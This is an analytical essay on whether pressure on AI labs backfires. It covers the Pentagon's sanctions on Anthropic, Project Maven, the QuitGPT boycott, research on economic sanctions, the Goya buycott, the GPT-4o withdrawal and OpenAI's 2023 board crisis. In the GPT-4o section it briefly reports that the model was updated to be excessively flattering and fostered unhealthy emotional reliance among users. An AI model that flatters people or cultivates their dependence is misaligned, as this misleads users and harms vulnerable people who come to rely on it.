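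Even on a sceptical reading, though, OpenAI's contract is no looser than "any lawful use". On paper, its models are therefore at least as restricted as Claude would have been if Anthropic had accepted, and the same is true of models from any other lab that took the Pentagon's standard clause. By the break-even condition, displacement alone did not make the refusal backfire. If it did backfire, the cause must lie outside the contracts.

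The replacement models may be worse at the job. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and a model that makes more mistakes analyzing intelligence could get people killed even under identical terms. This is plausible, but no one has publicly compared how often the models make mistakes in military use.

Anthropic may also have lost influence it could have used later. It held a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million, and a supplier in that position can warn its customer when a system is not ready. That influence may have been small, because the Pentagon had heard Anthropic's warnings for months and had not accepted its offer of joint research on making autonomous weapons more reliable.

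A third harm would be to other labs. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies said the measures would discourage professionals from debating the technology's dangers. A lab with doubts about a military contract may now keep them to itself. How likely labs are to stay quiet depends largely on the D.C. Circuit, since a lab that expects to win in court has less to fear.

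The dispute also brought some gains. It made contract terms front-page news, and OpenAI tightened its own within days. OpenAI might have negotiated some limits anyway, but without the public argument over Anthropic's contract, it had little apparent reason to reopen a deal it had just signed. Anthropic's refusal therefore probably left military AI slightly more restricted than acceptance would have, but far less restricted than Anthropic wanted.

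Anthropic might have done better by refusing more quietly. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin inferred that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it publicly and would plausibly have made a private deal afterwards. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing. If Lin is right, silence might have protected the company and perhaps some of its limits, but it would also have removed the pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic had shown some flexibility about safety commitments in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development on its own.

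### How far the Pentagon had moved

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within days.

Lin's injunction interrupted this process three weeks later, and the government's interest in Anthropic's next model complicated it. Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, in April for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, began deploying it that month. So the Pentagon had alternatives for ordinary use but apparently not for the most advanced cybersecurity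 work, which would have left Anthropic some bargaining power even while the Pentagon was trying to leave. It is not publicly known how much of the Pentagon's older use of Claude had ended by the autumn.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven gives some idea of how a refusal like Anthropic's looks several years later. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to have AI identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested the company's part in it, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It also pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

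Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the military, took over the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also won Maven contracts. In 2024 Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for the software that grew out of the project, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later. In February 2025 Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making it.

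Almost all of the work Google gave up therefore continued elsewhere. The withdrawal was ineffective, but this is weaker evidence that it backfired, because the Pentagon would presumably have expanded Maven with Google's help too. Palantir did become much more established in military AI than it had been in 2018. For several years the protest achieved what employees who objected to Google's involvement wanted, but it did very little for those who wanted less AI in warfare.

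Google left the project altogether and so had no say over how its successors would work, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay and keep two limits. A dispute over specific limits, unlike a departure, gives the public something to hold the next supplier to. But OpenAI's clauses could meet the same fate as Google's pledge, since OpenAI and the Pentagon can drop them whenever they next negotiate.

### Whether the sanction strengthened Anthropic

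The government said it was protecting military systems from an unreliable supplier. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Either way, the measures would have backfired in one important respect if they had made Anthropic stronger, which would be a case of entrenchment.

The measures clearly cost Anthropic some business. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competitor for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 if the full measures stood. By September, according to Defense News, it said that the designation had already cost it billions. These are Anthropic's own figures, and as the plaintiff it had good reason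 to estimate its losses generously. The injunction also came before most of the measures had taken full effect.

Anthropic gives similar warnings in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes the company's concern about lost revenue and damage to its reputation, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) lists the dispute among the risks it disclosed. Companies include almost every conceivable danger in these documents because investors can sue over an omission, so the warnings are little evidence of how large the damage is.

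The company nevertheless had a very good year, and investors were evidently not deterred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the same filing that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It reported a loss of about $80 billion, but only because its shares had risen so much in value that it had to revalue notes tied to them.

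The evidence suggests that the sanction hurt Anthropic less than the government intended, but not that it helped. Anthropic was growing very fast before February, and its new models would have attracted customers without a quarrel with the Pentagon. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but that is hard to blame on the sanction, since Lin had blocked most of it in March and the separate export order of June had also disrupted Anthropic's business. The one commercial gain closely linked to the dispute is the surge in downloads of Claude's app at the end of February, and consumer subscriptions are small compensation for the threatened loss of government and defence customers.

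Anthropic kept both limits, so the sanction did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for either, though it may have worked better as a warning to others.

### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT boycott began a few weeks before the Pentagon deal. Its organisers first objected to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology and to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group. The deal gave them a much larger audience. Sensor Tower, an app analytics company, reported that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. It estimated that US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling over the two days, and Claude's share of the US market also rose.

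A 295% rise means uninstalls were almost four times the previous day's number. It does not show how many people left, because that depends on how many normally leave. Suppose a hypothetical app is on 100 million phones and usually loses 100,000 a day. A 295% rise takes the loss to 395,000, which is under 0.4% of the total. If uninstalls return to normal on the Sunday, the app will have lost an extra 295,000 phones to the boycott, and the day-over-day change in uninstalls will be a fall of about 75%.

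Uninstalling the app also doesn't necessarily mean giving up ChatGPT. People can still use it in a browser, keep paying for a subscription, or reinstall the app a week later. But the deal and the anger about it almost certainly caused the jump in uninstalls, since the number ordinarily varies by only a few per cent from one day to the next and a jump this large came immediately after the deal. Claude's downloads are harder to interpret, because many people may have first heard of it when the president attacked it.

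Market share is a better guide to the lasting effect. ChatGPT's share was 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% in December 2025 and 46.4% in May 2026. It was already falling by about one percentage point a month before the boycott. At that pace it would have reached about 47.6% by May, only 1.2 points above the actual figure. Unless something else was holding ChatGPT's share up, the boycott accounts for at most that difference, because competitors were also releasing better models over those months.

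The boycott probably mattered more through publicity than through lost customers. OpenAI amended its contract while users were leaving and employees were complaining, and outsiders can't tell which pressure had more influence. The concession had clear limits. Altman told staff in early March that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were right, according to a transcript obtained by CNBC and quoted in *anthropic*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts by Beadon, Moody and colleagues.

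There is little sign that the QuitGPT boycott backfired. Users who switched to Claude moved to a lab that had held out for stricter military terms, so they did not go somewhere obviously worse. The boycott could still have done harm if the users who cared most about safety quit and those who remained demanded less of OpenAI, as Hirschman's argument about exit would predict. That effect is unlikely to have been large, because such a small share of users left.

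## Coalition reaction: when pressure unites the target's supporters

The US government's measures against Anthropic provoked a coalition reaction, in which other firms, AI employees and new users sided with the company. Political scientists have mostly studied such reactions in countries under foreign pressure, where they call a rise in public support for the government or leader a rally effect.

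A full coalition reaction has four steps:

1. The action signals a threat. People who depend on the target realise that they could lose something too.
2. The target describes the action as an attack on the whole group. When the League of Nations sanctioned Italy in 1935 for invading Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, Mussolini promised to reply with "our discipline, with our sobriety, and with our spirit of sacrifice", as Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, recount.
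3. People with something to lose coordinate. This is easiest when they already know each other, like the OpenAI employees who signed a letter threatening to leave after the board dismissed Altman, or the companies that campaign together against a bill.
4. Critics inside the group fall silent or leave, because agreeing with the outsiders now looks disloyal.

The fourth step probably does the most lasting damage to an intervener, because critics inside the company or country are the people who could have kept up the pressure. But a reaction can stall before then. Employees may not see an attack on their chief executive as an attack on them, or they may see it that way but have no way to organise.

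### How often sanctions work

Economic sanctions are the best-documented test of this process, because governments have used them hundreds of times. Hufbauer and colleagues define them as a government's deliberate withdrawal, or threatened withdrawal, of normal trade or financial relations. Hufbauer's later essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* reports 76 successes in 224 episodes from 1914 to 2014, or about a third. An episode counts as a success if the government imposing the sanctions got part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially to that result, a standard Hufbauer admits is tolerant.

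In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reexamined an earlier version of the same data, with 115 cases and 40 claimed successes. He accepted only five of the 40. In his view, direct or indirect force settled 18 of the others. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concessions. He did not count six as economic sanctions, and he found three too unclear to score. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4%.

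Most of this gap comes from the 18 cases involving force. Pape asks whether sanctions work by themselves, while Hufbauer asks whether they help. Hufbauer's question seems more useful to someone deciding whether to act, because governments rarely rely on a single tool. But the eight cases without a visible concession cast serious doubt on the higher figure. Early and Cilizoglu add in *Economic Sanctions in Flux* that most research on sanctions draws on 20th-century cases, although governments now use sanctions quite differently.

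Even on the generous count, two in three sanctions fail, but we can infer little from that about how often they backfire. Some of the reasons Hufbauer and colleagues give for failure have nothing to do with a coalition reaction. For instance, the measures may be too weak, or a rich ally may make up the target's losses. They also say that sanctions can unite the target country behind its government and send it looking for other suppliers. They think this kind of nationalistic reaction blunted the sanctions on Italy and later ones on Yugoslavia, Indonesia, Rhodesia and Nicaragua.

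Pressure can also unite the intervener's own allies against it. In 1981–82 the United States tried to stop a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe, and applied its sanctions to European firms working on the project. European governments refused to cooperate and began to wonder whether their own companies were the real target. The dispute between the allies left the sanctions ineffective.

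### Threats that never become sanctions

Any count of imposed sanctions leaves out many of the successes. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather give in than suffer them has good reason to do so as soon as it hears a believable threat. The sanctions are then never imposed, and the episode may never become public. In the remaining cases, the target was unusually stubborn or doubted that the threat was serious.

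*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) tested this with 195 disputes in which the United States threatened other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American law requires officials to make such threats openly, so researchers can find the ones that were never carried out. The United States never imposed sanctions in 69% of the disputes. It won significant concessions in 66.7% of these, compared with 41.7% of the disputes in which it imposed sanctions. The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the seven imposed sanctions did.

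The success rate was 59% across all 195 disputes but 42% where sanctions were imposed, so studying only imposed sanctions would understate it. The error may be larger for security disputes, where both governments often prefer to keep a threat secret. Drezner points out that only five of the 116 cases in Hufbauer's earlier data ended at the threat stage, and four of those five were complete successes.

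Stubborn targets are the ones that make the intervener carry out a threat, so none of this means that carrying it out makes a target more stubborn. Pape would also object that a country will give up a tariff more readily than a piece of territory. And the bias may partly run the other way, since governments may not threaten a target that they expect to refuse. But the basic point applies to AI, where hardly anyone hears of it if a lab quietly drops a plan after a regulator's warning or a word from its board. The famous confrontations are mostly those in which the target fought back, so judging from them would overstate how often targets resist pressure.

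### Russia after 2014

In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. In response, 37 countries froze assets, banned some people from travelling, restricted certain exports and limited Russian companies' access to foreign capital. President Putin's approval ratings stayed very high while the economy struggled, and many observers concluded that the sanctions had rallied Russians behind him. But the annexation happened at almost the same time and was itself extremely popular.

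Timothy Frye, a political scientist at Columbia University, tried to separate the two with survey experiments. *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) describes a November 2016 survey that asked 2,000 Russians to rate their support for the country's leadership from 1 to 5. Interviewers first reminded a random subset about the sanctions. Average support was 3.52 without a reminder, 3.40 after a reminder of American sanctions and 3.46 after a reminder of European ones. A rally effect should have made support higher after the reminders.

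Frye repeated the survey with 1,600 people in January 2017. Support was 3.59 without a reminder and 3.71 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Support rose to 3.95 when interviewers added that the United States had imposed the sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea. In Frye's later account, in The Moscow Times' *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rally Around the Flag in Russia* (2024), mentioning Crimea raised support even among people who had been sceptical of Putin.

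Frye concludes that Russians were rallying around the annexation rather than against the sanctions. This is probably right, but he describes no group that heard about Crimea alone, so some of the rise might reflect anger at foreigners for punishing something Russians approved of. The sanctions did hurt the intervener's reputation. In the first survey, the average rating of the United States fell from 2.10 to 1.92 among people reminded of its sanctions.

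Alexseev and Hale (2020), in *Crimea come what may*, combined an experiment with surveys from before and after the sanctions on Russia began. These were "smart" sanctions, designed to hit Putin's associates and spare the general public. Alexseev and Hale looked for two kinds of backfire: "scapegoating", in which a leader blames sanctions for hardship, and "rallying", in which people unite against an outside threat. They found neither in the population as a whole. Putin lost some support because of the sanctions, though far less than he had gained from annexing Crimea. But they did find signs of a "backlash of the better-off". Prosperous Russians had been more likely than others to oppose the regime, and after the sanctions they became more likely to support it.

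Votes seem to show the opposite. Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi (2023), in *Sanctions’ Impact on Elections*, asked whether the places that lost the most trade turned against the government. They first needed to know how much each of 75 regions would have exported without sanctions. For this they used a gravity model, a standard tool in trade economics that predicts trade between two places from their economic size and the obstacles between them. They kept the obstacles at their level before the sanctions and let everything else adjust. A region's loss was then

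*export loss = (predicted exports − actual exports) ÷ predicted exports*

Next, they compared this loss with the change in votes in about 2,300 districts between the last elections before the sanctions and the first ones after. An additional export loss of 2.9% (one standard deviation) was associated with a gain of 1.4 percentage points for Putin or his party. In total, the government gained about 6.3 points over the period. Most of the extra votes came from the Communists, who campaign more on Russia's lost greatness than on Marxism. Liberal parties neither gained nor lost.

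Gold and colleagues checked two objections. Export losses after 2014 did not predict how districts had shifted between earlier elections, so the harder-hit districts were not already moving towards Putin. Signs of fraud, such as suspiciously many results at round percentages, did not increase with export losses either. These checks do less to rule out the effects of other events that coincided with the sanctions. If the regions that traded most with the West were also the most enthusiastic about the annexation of Crimea, the results would look much the same.

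Even so, all three studies can be right, because a comparison between districts does not show how support changed in the country as a whole. Imagine two districts of equal size. Sanctions lower Putin's support by 3 points in both, because people everywhere are unhappy about the economy, but also raise it by 2 points in the district whose exporters suffer most. His support therefore falls by 3 points in one district and by 1 point in the other. Gold and colleagues would correctly report that the harder-hit district moved 2 points towards him relative to the other, and Alexseev and Hale would correctly report that he lost an average of 2 points. Gold and colleagues also estimate that sanctions raised the government's vote share by 13% in the average district, but only by assuming that a district with no trade losses would not have reacted at all.

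The studies also measure different things. A Communist voter who already thought well of Putin could start voting for him without giving him a higher score in Frye's survey. Everyone in that survey had lived under sanctions for more than two years, so reminding them of the sanctions could not show whether they had already rallied around him.

The evidence suggests that the sanctions pushed some nationalists and some prosperous Russians towards Putin but did not create his popularity. Firmer support at home would make him harder to dislodge, which is a mild form of entrenchment. It would not settle whether the sanctions backfired, because the countries that imposed them wanted to restrain Russia in Ukraine, and, as Gold and colleagues point out, it is hard to know whether Russian troops would have advanced further in 2014 without them.

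### Iran and Israel

The reported reaction in Iran looks much larger. *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity* (Farzanegan and Gholipour, 2026) compares Iranians' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, from 2005 and spring 2020. By the second survey, Iran was under the harshest American sanctions in its history, part of the Trump administration's "maximum pressure" campaign.

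| Share of Iranians who | 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| were "very proud" of their nationality | 62.8% | 83.5% |
| ranked strong defence as the country's main aim | 12.6% | 35.4% |
| had "a great deal" of confidence in the armed forces | 21.4% | 70.2% |
| had "a great deal" of confidence in the government | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| had "a great deal" of confidence in parliament | 12.5% | 19.9% |

These changes barely shrink after adjusting for differences between the two samples in age, income, religion and other characteristics. Farzanegan and Gholipour think the government successfully presented the sanctions as a threat to the nation, and that people responded by trusting the institution that defends it. This would explain why confidence in the army more than tripled while confidence in politicians hardly changed.

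Comparing two surveys fifteen years apart doesn't isolate the effect of the sanctions, because it picks up everything else that changed in between. The right baseline is Iran in 2020 without the sanctions. Farzanegan and Gholipour accept that they have found an association and not a proven cause, but they also describe the sanctions as the only major external shock of the period. That is hard to accept because the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, one of Iran's most prominent generals, in January 2020, about two months before the second survey, which could easily have raised confidence in the army by itself. Part of the change was also worldwide, since the average share of people ranking defence first rose from 11% to 21.8% across the countries surveyed. In Russia, which was also under sanctions, the share who were "very proud" of their nationality was 44.2% both before and after.

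Quarterly data are more mixed. *International Sanctions and Internal Conflict* (Farzanegan and Gutmann, 2025) compared a newspaper-based index of the severity of sanctions on Iran with experts' ratings of the risk of unrest between 2001 and 2020. When sanctions unexpectedly tightened, the risk of civil disorder and terrorism rose, but the risk of civil war fell. Hardship seems to have made some Iranians angrier while making an organised challenge to the state less likely. Farzanegan and Gutmann suggest that nationalism may be one reason, and cite research in which even the moderate opposition became friendlier to the government under broad sanctions. If that is right, Iran reached the fourth step, at which internal critics soften, even though not everyone rallied to the government.

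Israel is a useful contrast because people in a democracy have less reason to hide their opinions from pollsters. In November 2015 the European Union told its members to label goods from Israeli settlements in occupied territory, so that shoppers would not take them for products of Israel itself. The economic cost was small. In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit found that the decision still increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. In their experiment, which varied the kind of sanction and who imposed it, people became more willing to make concessions only when they imagined a comprehensive boycott by a key ally, which was very unlikely to happen.

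The labels backfired if the EU hoped to make Israelis more willing to compromise. But the EU's official goal was to inform consumers, and by that standard public anger in Israel was a side effect. The study is still strong evidence that a coalition reaction can occur without much material harm. The labels were largely symbolic, so they gave people a reason to feel attacked but little reason to give in, which may be the worst combination for an intervener.

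Who intervenes also seems to matter. In Hufbauer's figures, sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when relations had been cordial beforehand and 18% of the time when they had been hostile. Hufbauer argues that friends have more to lose by holding out. It must also be harder to persuade people that a friend is attacking them. If the same holds for AI labs, a warning from respected researchers or long-standing investors should be less likely to unite a lab's staff in opposition than the same warning from a campaign group that wants the lab to close.

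Contrary to the usual case for moving gradually, Hufbauer also recommends imposing sanctions at full strength from the start, because slow, incremental sanctions may strengthen a government by giving it time to mobilise nationalism. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5 years. Those averages are weak support for his advice, since governments usually lift sanctions when they succeed and continue them when they don't.

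### The Goya boycott

Customers can form coalitions too, even without organising. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of Goya Foods, a large American seller of Latin food, praised President Trump at the White House. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, and his supporters responded with a "buycott", buying Goya products to show support for the company.

The boycott of Goya dominated social media, but the buycott had a larger effect on sales. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, 2023) estimates from purchase data that Goya's sales rose by 22%, then returned to their earlier level within three weeks. Sales increased sharply in heavily Republican counties and did not fall much in heavily Democratic ones. Goya's regular customers, many of them Latino, mostly kept buying its beans, perhaps because they liked the brand or had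 no convenient substitute.

Judged by sales, the boycott seems to have backfired for those three weeks, since Goya sold more than it otherwise would have. It is less clear that the boycott caused the increase. Some Trump supporters may have bought Goya products because of what Unanue said, and might have done so even if nobody had objected. The Crimea case has the same difficulty, because the act that provoked the punishment was itself popular. The boycott probably did add to sales, because people would have had little reason to call for Goya's defense if nobody had been attacking it.

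A boycott is most likely to provoke this reaction when it divides people along existing political lines and the target's opponents were already buying little from it. Goya's new defenders could add far more purchases than its critics could withdraw. QuitGPT also had a partisan side, but ChatGPT had a huge number of users who could leave, and its later market share suggests that any counter-buying was too small to outweigh the departures.

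### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older one, GPT-4o. It had expected little resistance to what looked like a product upgrade. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an optional "legacy" model.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and some users described it as a friend who had died. About 13% expressed a practical dependence, such as a working routine built around the model. Because the removal was sudden, both groups had the same complaint and somebody to blame for it, even though their losses were quite different.

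Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned this loss, against 14.9% of other posts. The share rose to 51.6% in posts that said OpenAI had "forced" or "imposed" the change, but there were only 31 of these, and the finding is partly circular because a complaint about being forced is already close to a claim about rights. These posts were no more likely than others to express grief, which suggests that being overruled provoked something distinct from sadness. All the posts came from 381 accounts, a tiny and unusually committed fraction of ChatGPT's users.

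The protest also illustrates how exit options affect a coalition reaction. Users could easily have switched to another chatbot, but many felt that the companion they had lost existed only inside GPT-4o. Lai found few posts about moving elsewhere and many demanding that OpenAI reverse its decision. In Hirschman's terms, these users turned to voice because exit could not give them what they wanted. An intervener who removes every alternative therefore reduces displacement but may face a stronger coalition, because people who cannot leave have more reason to resist.

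Safety was at most part of the reason OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The company was launching a new flagship product and presented the change mainly as technical progress. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) sets out some safety concerns about the older model. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o purely to protect emotionally reliant users, the people most at risk would have fought hardest to get it back.

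The August withdrawal fell short as a safety measure but probably did not backfire. The most attached users got GPT-4o back, while everyone else stayed on GPT-5 unless they chose to switch. Total reliance on GPT-4o was therefore almost certainly lower than if it had remained the default. The main downside was that the removal created an organised movement, which was still active in March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from the movement's first eight months.

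That movement did not save GPT-4o. In September 2025 OpenAI began switching some emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen, and this became another grievance. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice, and this time it did not reverse the decision. The notice may have helped, but users had also had six more months to get used to the replacement, and OpenAI knew from August what kind of protest to expect.

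## The removal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board

Employees can put more pressure on a lab than users can, because the lab cannot run without them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he had his job back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Whether the dismissal backfired, as it appears to have, depends on what the board was trying to achieve and on what would have become of OpenAI if the board had done nothing.

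Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later accused Altman of betraying its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The witnesses testified under oath, but most had taken part in the crisis and had their own conduct to defend.

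### Whether it was a safety intervention

In its announcement, the board gave one reason for removing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid" with it, and offered no examples. The directors who took over hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to this summary, the old board acted because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, and believed that removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges".

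The former directors describe the same loss of trust as a failure of oversight. Helen Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright, which made it very hard for the board to do its job. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Tasha McCauley, another director who removed him, testified that the board doubted it could trust what he said. She also doubted that the non-profit board had meaningful oversight of the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise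 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A factory inspector who can no longer trust the manager's records has a safety problem, even if he hasn't found a dangerous machine.

At least one of the incidents behind the loss of trust in Altman concerned a safety check. According to Futurism, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Before the directors removed Altman, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director himself, had told them of a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo. He later admitted that he had heard it second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

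The removal was therefore an indirect safety intervention. OpenAI's founding documents made the directors responsible for ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and they wanted a chief executive whose word they could rely on. They had not identified a hazard that they wanted to stop. The fairest measure of success is whether the board could afterwards find out what management was doing and act on it. When outsiders call the episode a disaster, most are probably judging it by a separate measure, the amount of safety work at OpenAI.

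### Preparations in secret

Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had thought it impossible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". By autumn 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors. These were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

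The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, he sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he knew about it. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

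Most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati. Sutskever suggested several colleagues for the directors to question, but he did not know whether anyone had questioned them, and he had not spoken to most of them himself. When asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He testified that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

The memo may well have been right. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But the directors had relied heavily on one senior witness without getting a commitment from her to repeat her claims in public.

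They also had some reason to hurry. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman then tried to have her removed from the board, according to OODA Loop. Sutskever himself had at one point supported her departure. If Altman and Brockman voted together, the critics had a majority of four to two. Without Toner it would have been three to two, and one new director friendly to Altman would have produced a tie.

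### The five days

The board announced the dismissal on a Friday, appointed Murati interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition". It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned in protest the same day.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman before they could start a new company or join a competitor such as Google.

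In 24 hours, Microsoft's lawyers set up a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella testified, according to The American Bazaar, that matching the pay and shares of Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff might have cost nearly $25 billion. Spread over all 770 employees, that would be about $32 million each. Senior people would have received far more than this average, but it gives some idea of what OpenAI's staff stood to lose if the company fell apart and nobody made them a matching offer.

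Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". According to McCauley's testimony, the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. This is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, because the non-profit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a business, but it must have alarmed any employee who heard it.

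Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had approached the other first, that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that Toner seemed the keenest. Toner has publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputes Sutskever's recollection that the others favoured a merger. No public record of the call settles the disagreement. The talks ended very quickly, which Sutskever attributed to practical obstacles raised by Anthropic.

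Murati did not defend the dismissal, though her evidence had helped bring it about. She soon moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the board replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Toner testified that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team about her part in the dismissal. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, without realising "that she was the wind". When Altman asked Murati in a text exchange during the crisis whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

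By Monday most of the staff had signed the letter, threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also signed it, and testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. After he returned, he told staff that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

### Why the board gave way

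Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees decided the outcome, although nobody used it. The offer let employees threaten to leave together with little risk to themselves. Otherwise, several hundred people would have had to find new jobs separately, and many would probably have waited to see how the new chief executive performed.

The offer also weakened the argument, attributed to Toner, that closing OpenAI could serve its mission. That might have been true if the work had stopped, but the same researchers would have continued it at Microsoft without a non-profit board overseeing them. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. Once the staff were ready to leave, even a board that cared only about safety had a good reason to take Altman back.

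Some employees reasoned the same way. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed the letter because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes her saying that the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate" was "for Sam to return". She expected nearly all the work to continue somewhere more harmful, which by the break-even condition would have made the dismissal backfire.

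Campbell's testimony suggests that the letter was a poor measure of Altman's popularity. Suppose an employee would most like OpenAI to survive under a new chief executive, would accept its survival under Altman, and would least like everyone to move to Microsoft. She might refuse to sign if she thought most colleagues would stay. If she expected them to leave, OpenAI's survival under someone new would no longer seem possible, and signing would be the best way to prevent the move to Microsoft. Each signature would also make other employees more confident that their colleagues were leaving. Almost the whole staff could therefore sign even if a fair number of them shared the board's doubts. Campbell is only one witness, though, and she was speaking more than two years later, after leaving the company. Plenty of her colleagues presumably signed because they admired Altman or wanted to protect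 their shares.

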